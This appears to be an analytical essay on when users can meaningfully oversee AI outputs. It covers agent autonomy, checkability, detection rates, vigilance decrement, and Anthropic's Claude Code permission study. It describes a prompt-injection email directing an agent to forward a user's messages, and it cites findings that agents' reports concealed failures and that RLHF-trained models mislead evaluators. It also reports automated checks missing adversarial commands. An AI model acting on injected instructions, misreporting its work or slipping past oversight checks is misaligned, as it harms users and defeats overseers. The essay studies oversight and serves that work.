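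Agents are the hardest case for premise 1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight suit a classifier, a system that gives a person a label or score to consider. An agent does much of its work between messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs the user. If someone asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip, it reads the photos, sorts the expenses and files the claim in the company's system. Unless it has to pause before filing, the user won't see a mistake until the company has received the claim.

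Attackers can take advantage of this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. An email might tell the agent to forward the user's last ten messages, for example. If the agent complies, the messages are sent before the user has anything to judge. The agent's final report may not help either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

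The best reply is that providers and users can decide which actions need approval first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* presents an agent's autonomy as a deliberate choice by its developers, separate from its capabilities. In Anthropic's products, users can allow an action every time, require approval for it or block it. Someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation. For long tasks, Claude Code can show its whole plan for approval before it starts, and the user can still interrupt it later.

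A user who approves an agent's plan has not approved everything the agent then does. In Anthropic's example, a company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly limit that the agent had no information about, so the original plan could not have covered it. The agent stops to ask, but the user depends on it to detect that it should. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

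The defender has a better answer, which is that judging an action afterwards is nearly as good as judging it beforehand if the user can undo it without loss. Anthropic's researchers estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, in a sample of nearly a million that Claude itself classified. That is still about 8,000 actions, and users can't restore a deleted file if they don't notice it is missing. For agents, premise 1 should therefore require the user to judge every irreversible action before the agent takes it. A provider can build a system that meets this condition if it can identify those actions in advance.

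### Who can refuse, and who pays?

Premise 4 combines the power to refuse an output with a reason to use that power. The claimant in version C has both, because she can ignore the chatbot and will owe the money if it is wrong. Her partner and children may also suffer, but she has good reason to protect them.

Her stake in the answer does not make her better at judging it. When the claimant makes the decision, the office can more easily treat a mistake as hers, so it has less reason to pay for the supervision that the conclusion relies on. A defender can reply that a public office has duties to claimants whatever its incentives, but such duties help only if someone enforces them. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, for example, state that using AI does not reduce public services' responsibility for decisions, and call for meaningful human review where AI could affect individuals.

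Version A raises a different problem, because the adviser can refuse a letter but the claimant bears the consequences of the adviser's mistake. Suppose the adviser approves the letter about the part-time job after a quick glance. By the time the debt comes to light, the adviser may have changed jobs. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses a system, and asks whether the person affected can still understand and challenge the professional's decision. The claimant had little reason to doubt the letter, because it came from a public office and an adviser had approved it.

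If an asylum caseworker accepts a wrong AI summary, the applicant may lose the right to stay, a much more serious harm than a debt. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses two such tools against the UK Government's playbook, and its criticisms include inadequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions.

Premise 4 allows for such cases by accepting a user who "answers for" the people harmed. A defender can point out that doctors and lawyers also make decisions that can harm others, and that society relies on their training, professional duties and liability. This is a good reply where the user is answerable. For that to be true in the benefits office, the office would have to record who approved each letter and give claimants a way to complain and recover their losses. If it does neither, the adviser does not answer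 for the claimants and premise 4 is false.

It can also become false after the user has made a decision. Relins and Birks give the example of an AI-written summary of an incident report, which an officer may accept as routine paperwork. Later, a supervisor reads the summary when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The officer could have refused the summary but did not know what would depend on it, and the supervisor, who does know, may never have seen the original report. The best reply is to treat the supervisor as a new user and check whether all five premises hold again. For them to hold, the supervisor must at least be able to see the report and know that an AI system wrote the summary.

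None of this shows that a second approver would solve the problem. Caddy's supervisor bears no more of the harm than the adviser does. A second person may have more expertise or less pressure to finish, which are good reasons to involve one, but they concern premises 2 and 3. The claimant with a year's debt needs someone to tell her that the letter was wrong and to put it right, which an extra approval before it was sent would not do.

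## When a user can tell a right answer from a wrong one

Premise 2 of the argument for lighter supervision is that the user can tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose the benefits office's system wrongly writes that a part-time job will not affect a claimant's payments. An adviser who knows the rules spots the mistake at once. The claimant might find it too if she had half an hour with the official guidance, but not while an employer is on the phone asking whether she can start on Monday. The same error therefore differs in checkability across these cases. Checkability is how far a given user, with the time and information at hand, can tell a right output from a wrong one.

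Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the particular output, user and situation, not just on the AI system. It concerns only what users are able to do, since premise 3 covers whether they bother to check.

### What a check requires

A user can tell a right answer from a wrong one only if something makes it right or wrong. For the tenant's question about notice, the law or the contract fixes the period. A student who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a friend has no such standard to check the answer against. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) notes that answers about interpersonal conflicts and life decisions cannot be objectively verified.

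Checking must also take less time than doing the task, or the AI saves no time. If a letter takes *d* minutes to write, a draft takes *c* minutes to check, and the adviser rejects and rewrites a share *p* of the drafts, each letter takes *c* + *pd* minutes on average. This is less than *d* only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*. For example, if writing takes 20 minutes, checking takes 5 and the adviser rejects 3% of drafts, the average is 5.6 minutes. But if the adviser has to look up every rule and reconstruct the claimant's case, checking may also take 20 minutes, in which case the draft saves no time.

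Whether users can judge an output also depends on what they know. A programmer can usually judge code in a language they write every day. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts over-rely on AI especially when they work slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, call this "Professional Domain Drift". Because the task looks familiar and seems to fall within their professional authority, experts may not notice that they have left the field they can judge. The idea is plausible, but the pilot tested how language models respond to different user profiles and involved no human users, so it can't show how often people drift.

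To tell a right answer from a wrong one, a user needs evidence that is independent of the system. A claimant can get it from the government's page on part-time work, but not by asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" Language models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback, according to earlier research cited in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models were less accurate at evaluating answers to questions on which they could not improve a faulty answer by themselves. A chatbot's check of its own work is therefore less reliable when the user needs it most. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT, which flagged none of the 42 cases in which a chart was unusable or less usable than it should have been.

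Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared different kinds of evidence. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. A third saw an explanation written by an AI. The instructions described it as a different AI that would check the answer, but the researchers had prompted it to justify the answer.

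People who saw explanations took 25 seconds on average to reach a correct judgement, compared with 33 for those who saw the paragraphs and 46 for those who saw the full article. But they accepted 87% of the answers when only about 70% were right, and they missed more of the wrong ones than either of the other groups. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (81% to 86%), because people who accept nearly every answer judge the correct ones correctly. An explanation that set out the case for and against an answer might do less harm, but a user who asks a chatbot to explain its answer will often get the kind Irons and colleagues tested.

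Users need time to check an answer, even when they have good evidence. A tenant with a week to answer the landlord's letter can look up the law, but during an argument on the doorstep can only read out what the chatbot wrote. At 46 seconds each, 100 claims of the kind Irons and colleagues used would take 77 minutes to check against the full source.

The user must also be able to act on the result. The tenant can ignore a wrong answer, but an adviser in version B who spots an error a minute after the letter has gone out can only send a correction. Some of the novices in *Vibe Visualizing* saw that a chart was wrong but failed to fix it. One found that a small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". This condition concerns the use of a check and overlaps with premise 4, the power to refuse, but it belongs here because finding an error does not protect users who cannot act on it.

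### How oversight researchers draw the line

Two frameworks for human oversight cover much of the same ground. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have four things:

- Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
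- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor successfully, overseers must have access to the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, which includes having the authority and skill to do so, and a suitable intervention must be feasible at that moment.

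| What a user's check requires | Sterz and colleagues | *Keeping an Eye on AI* |
|---|---|---|
| A standard of correctness | Epistemic access | Interpretation |
| A cost below that of doing the task | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart |
| Knowledge of the subject | Epistemic access | Interpretation and capability |
| Independent evidence | Epistemic access | Availability |
| Enough time | Epistemic access and causal power | Availability and detection |
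| Power to act on the result | Causal power | Capability and feasibility |

Neither framework compares the effort of checking an output with the effort of doing the task. That makes sense for people whose job is oversight, because their employer pays them to check. But a user usually turned to the AI to save effort, and a check that takes as much effort as the AI saved defeats the purpose. The left-hand column omits self-control and fitting intentions for a different reason, which is that they affect whether a user who can check actually does.

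Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, a claimant who had no way of knowing that the chatbot was wrong is not morally responsible for missing the error, even if the provider's terms make users responsible for what they do with its outputs. Legal responsibility may differ, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their definition with legal ones.

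### Finding an answer and checking one

Many problems are much harder to solve than to check. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 could divide it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and the first division without a remainder would be the 24th, by 89. If an AI suggests 89 × 97, the person can confirm it with one multiplication. This asymmetry is the best general reply to Relins and Birks's dilemma about police analyses, because the person can confirm an answer they didn't already know and didn't have to look for.

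The advantage disappears when the AI claims that something does not exist. Suppose it reports that 8,641 has no such pair of numbers. The report is correct, but a user who checks it by division has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

Some claims in a benefits letter are easier to check than others. An adviser can check an earnings limit by reading the rule that sets it, if the letter names that rule. But if the letter says that nothing else affects the claimant's payments, the adviser has to go through everything else that might. Omissions, such as a missing deadline, are also hard to catch because the adviser has to know or find out what the letter should include.

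Most everyday outputs have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard. How hard a check is depends partly on the user's tools. To check the total of 40 expenses by hand, the user has to add them all up again. A spreadsheet can do this quickly, and its result doesn't depend on the language model.

An answer with a cited source, like a multiplication, is relatively easy to check. The user can open the link and see whether the passage supports the claim. This works well when the passage is short and the source is sound, but it does not reveal a better source that the AI left out or a later amendment to a cited rule.

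Programmers check code with unit tests, which run small parts of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A function that counts the days between two dates may pass ten tests and still go wrong on 29 February if none of them involves a leap year. If one agent wrote both the function and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so the tests are not independent evidence that the function is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests.

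Users have more trouble judging a summary of a document they haven't read. If the summary gives page references, they can quickly check a few statements against the original. But the most serious fault in a summary is often an omission, such as a condition on page 60 that reverses the conclusion, and users have to read the document to rule that out. Irons and colleagues found that people judged lists and summaries less accurately than short facts. For those longer answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI's explanation.

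Users lack the knowledge to check a translation into a language they can't read. If an adviser has the system translate a letter into Polish for a claimant who reads no English, the adviser understands only the original and the claimant only the translation, so neither can compare the two. The adviser could have another system translate the Polish back into English, which might expose a missing "not" but could also introduce new errors or smooth over a clumsy phrase. How easily an output can be checked depends heavily on who checks it, and a colleague who reads both languages could check this letter in minutes.

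Some questions, such as whether the claimant should take the part-time job, have no single right answer. The facts in the answer, such as how the job would affect her payments, can be checked like any others. But the system can't be wrong in the same sense about how she should weigh the money against time with her children. If she rejects its recommendation because she disagrees with it, an adviser would be mistaken to count that as a detected error.

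### A proof too long to read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, and nobody could read it. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

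Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading the proof at a line a second, without sleep, would need more than six months.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four separate checks that supported that verdict. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some by third parties and in different programming languages, then accepted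 every step.

People only had to judge whether the formal statement, a tiny fraction of the 17 million lines, expressed what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Computers checked the rest. The proof is among the longest outputs an AI system has produced, but it is far easier to check than a two-page summary of a contract the user hasn't read, because the rules of logic define exactly what counts as a valid step.

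The checking programs can have faults too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core checker and its alternatives during 2026, partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked. The Lean community responded with more independently written checkers, and with two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. These checkers meet the condition of independent evidence about as fully as possible.

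The words "checked in Lean" can still mislead readers who don't look at what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post adds that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these cases, the paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. But a reader who assumed that the code always covered the main theorem would have been wrong about more than one in eight of these theorems, even if all the code was valid.

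A check can also show that an output is right before anyone understands why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate machine check, which found no errors, and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version, dated 22 November, ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 numbered hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

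Little of this applies to ordinary prose. The benefits office could run a claimant's hours and wages through a conventional calculator programmed with the rules and compare the result with the amount in the letter. This would give the claimant strong, independent evidence about the amount, but no such program could confirm that the letter answered the question she meant to ask, or that she had remembered to mention her second job.

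### Signs that mislead people who check

Users who lack knowledge or independent evidence have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Across two main experiments, 301 people saw answers from three language models, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most participants given multiple-choice questions lacked specialist knowledge, and those given trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

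The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer is rated as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so very little of the models' useful information about their own reliability reached the reader.

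Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. On the multiple-choice questions where participants overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. The models are now old, but the finding is mainly about readers. These readers had almost nothing but the text to go on, so a claimant with the official guidance open might do better.

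Fluent writing has a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy, and others in which users took the mere presence of citations as one. A citation helps a user check an answer only if the user opens it. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* cites research showing that repetition makes a statement easier to process and therefore more believable. A chatbot that repeats a claim in its opening, bullet points and conclusion may make the claim more believable without adding evidence.

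Polished output is a particular problem for users who wait for a warning sign before checking. Some of the people surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) checked only results that looked "suspicious". This catches a chart with overlapping labels or a letter addressed to the wrong person, but not an outdated earnings limit in a well-written paragraph, which looks just like a current one. The students' own accounts of AI mistakes suggest the same pattern. They caught obvious errors in familiar subjects and missed subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects, where they most needed help.

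People also overestimate how well they can check AI outputs. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants' confidence in their ability to verify AI solutions exceeded their actual ability by 32.2 percentage points. If the benefits office asks its advisers whether they can judge the system's letters, the advisers will probably overstate their ability.

### Are stronger models harder to judge?

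A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to see. The best-known evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly and so could reward answers that merely look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that human evaluators were more likely to accept a model's wrong outputs as correct after this training, by 24% for questions about long stories and 18% for programming problems.

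ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later weakened that evidence considerably. It found that the original code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of examples. The separate model that scored its answers during training did not see the story. When the reviewers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model in one of the set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with almost no change from 50% in the original. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, J. Wen of the original team defends the set-up as realistic.

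The dispute bears on premise 2 whichever side is right about realism. When the reviewers again withheld most of the story from the newer model and its scorer, the model learned little beyond guessing. Training can reward correct answers only if the scorer has the evidence to recognise them. A claimant who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up before seeing how it affects her payments is in much the same position as the scorer without the story.

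There is little direct evidence about the newest models, partly because their errors are hard to collect. Even the small open model that Irons and colleagues used got all 15 answers right at the first attempt, so the researchers had to prompt it to produce plausible wrong ones. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* says that mistakes may become fewer or more subtle as models advance, and that people's inclination to check may also change. The Riemann proof suggests that outputs from more capable models need not be harder to judge if the models can deliver them in a form that a computer can check, but advice to a benefits claimant seldom comes in that form.

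Fewer but subtler errors could still leave users better off. If the benefits office's serious errors fell from 30 a month to 3, but claimants went from noticing half of them to noticing none, 3 a month would get through instead of 15. The claimants' judgement would have contributed nothing to this improvement, and the office could no longer give that judgement as its reason for lighter supervision.

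## How many errors a checker catches

Premise 3 of the argument for lighter supervision is that the user does check. Some checking works better than others, and an adviser can read every letter and still miss a wrong one. A checker's performance is described by the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the checker catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the checker rejects.

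Suppose the adviser in version A reads all 1,000 of the month's letters and catches 60% of the 30 that contain a serious error. The adviser stops 18 of those 30 and lets 12 through. If the adviser also holds back 5% of the 970 correct letters, 48 or 49 people wait longer for correct advice, and only about a quarter of the letters the adviser stops contain a serious error.

As errors become rarer, the adviser stops more correct letters for each wrong one. If a better system made 3 serious errors a month instead of 30, an adviser with the same catch and false-alarm rates would stop about 2 wrong letters and 50 correct ones. The adviser is as skilled as before, but a manager who sees 50 correct letters held up to catch 2 wrong ones may well ask the adviser to stop fewer letters.

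Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. With 30 errors in 1,000 letters, an adviser who approves everything unread makes the right decision 97% of the time. The careful adviser, who catches 18 errors but holds back 48 good letters, does so 94% of the time.

### Reading a tenth of the letters

The office could have software pick out the letters most likely to be wrong. Suppose it selects 100 letters containing 21 of the 30 serious errors (70%), and the adviser reads only those and catches 80% of the errors among them. The adviser stops about 17 wrong letters and about 13 go out, including 9 that the software never selected. About one more wrong letter goes out than when the adviser read everything, but the adviser reads only a tenth as many letters.

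The alert and the adviser work one after the other, so together they catch 70% of 80% of the errors, or 56%. An adviser who reads every letter has to catch more than 56% to do better. At five minutes a letter, that adviser also spends 83 hours a month reading instead of 8.

If the office has 83 hours available, it could combine the two approaches by having the adviser read the 100 selected letters first and the other 900 afterwards. How much this adds depends on why the adviser does better on the selected letters. The adviser may be more alert when reading a short pile with many errors. If the adviser still catches 60% of the 9 errors in the other pile, the total rises to about 22. Alternatively, the alert may select the errors that are easy to see. In that case, an adviser who catches 80% of the easy errors and 60% overall catches only about 1 of the 9 hard ones, so the extra 75 hours of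 reading would stop about one more letter.

| What the adviser reads | Hours a month | Serious errors stopped | Serious errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 letters | 83 | 18 | 12 |
| The 100 selected letters | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| The selected letters, then the rest | 83 | 18 to 22 | 8 to 12 |

Under the alert arrangement, one group of people can keep receiving incorrect letters, and the totals don't show this. If the software always overlooks mistakes about carers, for example, no adviser ever reads the incorrect letters that carers receive month after month.

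Checkers may become unable to read everything that AI systems produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees responded by building tools to show them what the agents were doing.

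An office can't calculate its detection rate from its ordinary records. An adviser who stopped 18 wrong letters may have caught 18 of 20 errors or 18 of 60. To measure the rate, the office has to plant known errors, as airports do when they add simulated threats to X-ray images of luggage. If the adviser catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, so the office still wouldn't know whether the adviser catches more than 56% of errors. Narrowing the margin to four percentage points either way would take nearly 600 planted errors.

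### Two ways to miss an error

An adviser can miss an error because the letter looked right, or because it looked odd but not odd enough to stop. Psychologists distinguish these cases with signal detection theory, which assumes that every letter arouses some suspicion. Wrong letters arouse more on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The adviser chooses to stop a letter when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two groups' average suspicion, divided by their spread.

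If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for good and wrong letters, an adviser with 60% detection and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.9. If complaints about delays then lead the adviser to raise the threshold until false alarms fall to 1%, detection falls to 33% at the same d′. The office holds back about 10 good letters a month instead of 48, but sends out 20 wrong ones instead of 12.

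The original threshold is better if a serious error does more than about five times as much harm as a delayed letter, which a year of debt surely does. If only 3 letters in 1,000 were wrong, a serious error would have to do about 50 times as much harm to justify that threshold. An adviser who becomes less suspicious as errors become rarer may therefore be acting sensibly, even though a larger share of them gets through.

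### Attention over a long session

Research on sustained attention began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for tank crews, notes that the observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Mackworth to investigate. In the experiments Mackworth published from 1948, people watched a clock hand for up to two hours and reported when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

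Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews more than 75 years of research on it. In Mackworth's studies, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a memo asking advisers to concentrate probably wouldn't help.

Researchers still disagree about what declines with time on task. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect to a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different task, found that sensitivity itself fell. For a time the pace of the task seemed to explain the conflict, with slow tasks making the threshold stricter and fast ones reducing sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently questioned whether fast tasks do reduce sensitivity, partly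 because people raise so few false alarms in many of these experiments.

Another, simpler explanation is that people stop looking for part of the time. Suppose the adviser with 60% detection and 5% false alarms approves every second letter unread. Both rates halve, to 30% and 2.5%. The adviser judges the letters they read just as before, but from the records alone they would seem both more reluctant to stop letters and worse at recognising errors (d′ appears to fall from 1.9 to about 1.4). Klein and Feltmate warn that this inattention is hard to distinguish from the other two causes.

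In the best evidence from real work, however, experts' detection of cancer did not change over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the breast X-rays of more than a million women in England, which 360 experts had examined at their own pace. The experts also became faster during a session, going from 74 seconds a case to 55, and raised fewer false alarms. They recalled 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case.

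Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the experts' threshold for recalling women rose during a session while their sensitivity stayed the same. The experts began by recalling so many women that a somewhat stricter threshold mainly spared those with minimal signs of cancer from recall. But a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found a small decline, with radiologists detecting 5% fewer cancers by the hundredth case than in the first ten. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues caution that the order of the cases could explain this decline, for instance if radiologists left difficult ones until later.

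Of 608 studies of the vigilance decrement found in a medical database, only four took place in real working conditions. Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem, because a volunteer who misses a jump of the clock hand harms nobody. An adviser in version A, who opens each letter when ready and can take a break, works more like the X-ray experts than like Mackworth's volunteers. In version B, where letters go out after an hour whether or not anyone is looking, the adviser's job is closer to that of the volunteers.

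### Errors that hardly ever appear

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they aren't tired. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier experiments showing that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets they search for in images when 10% or fewer of the images contain one.

*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which people looked for two kinds of target in the same session and missed the rarer kind more often. General tiredness or distraction can't be the whole cause, because it would have affected both kinds alike.

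One explanation is that people adjust two thresholds when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner, and they require more evidence before they report something. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays the same. For an adviser, this would mean skimming the letter and then letting a doubtful sentence pass. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also apply this explanation to long sessions.

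The effect can be very large for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

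The benefits office's overall error rate of 3% could therefore be falsely reassuring. It may include dozens of different mistakes, some of which appear in only one letter in 1,000. An adviser who sees wrong earnings limits every week will look for them, but may never have seen a letter that confuses two kinds of carer's payment. A better system could make every kind of mistake rarer, and advisers less likely to look for any of them.

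The results from luggage screening may not apply to letters, because an adviser who knows the rules may notice a false statement without looking for it. Skilled people can also be good at finding rare targets. About 1% of the women in the English study had cancer. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 came to light through symptoms in the next three years. But two experts examined each woman's X-rays, and they knew exactly what they were looking for.

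The alert in the benefits office raises the share of wrong letters in the adviser's pile from 3% to 21%, which should help the adviser catch them. Wolfe's team tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, and the only one that worked also made targets more common. The team mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. The office can probably tolerate some extra false alarms, because the selected pile contains only 79 correct letters. Even if the adviser held back 15% of them, 12 people would wait for their advice, compared with 48 when the adviser reads everything.

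### One dangerous command among the prompts

A programmer using a coding agent faces both problems, because the agent repeatedly asks for approval and nearly every request is harmless. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) compares users of the company's coding agent with an automated check that allows or blocks each action in their place.

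Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most probably were. The company adds that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do turn down some requests. However, a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors users caught either.

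By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, from which the rest follows:

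| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, and catching those six required 1,053 people to answer prompts throughout their sessions. If the testers had been as good at spotting these commands as the others, they would have caught about 17. A second checker adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people too. The errors that the benefits office's alert overlooks may likewise be harder for the adviser.

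The total of 943 also depends on the assumption that people would behave the same with the check running. They might be less attentive if they knew something else was guarding them, or more attentive if the check handled the routine commands and passed them only the doubtful ones.

The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This decline is much steeper than the one Mackworth found, and the X-ray experts showed no decline over 200 cases. The difference in task may explain much of this, since the experts' job was to find cancer, while the testers were interrupted by each prompt and hadn't been told to expect anything dangerous. Some of the decline may also have come from differences between testers, because those who had answered 50 prompts by the time the dangerous one appeared may have been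 the quickest to click.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work for longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual. These influences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but a programmer guarding years of their own work could well do much better than 14%.

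More seriously, the announcement gives no false alarm rate for the automated check. A check that blocked every command would have a 100% detection rate but be useless. Some indirect signs suggest the real one is usable. At Gusto, a company that uses it, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic also reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But those users chose to switch it on, and may already have been more productive.

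Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

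These percentages describe flagged sessions only, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and if they tend to keep manual approval for their most delicate work, a mistake in those sessions is more likely to be serious whoever is checking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for "sensitive work" and unfamiliar code. The planted commands are better evidence because the testers and the check were given the same ones.

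The check makes mistakes too, and allowed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it still missed 7% of these attacks. Anthropic notes that they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate in normal use may differ.

### From approving commands to interrupting them

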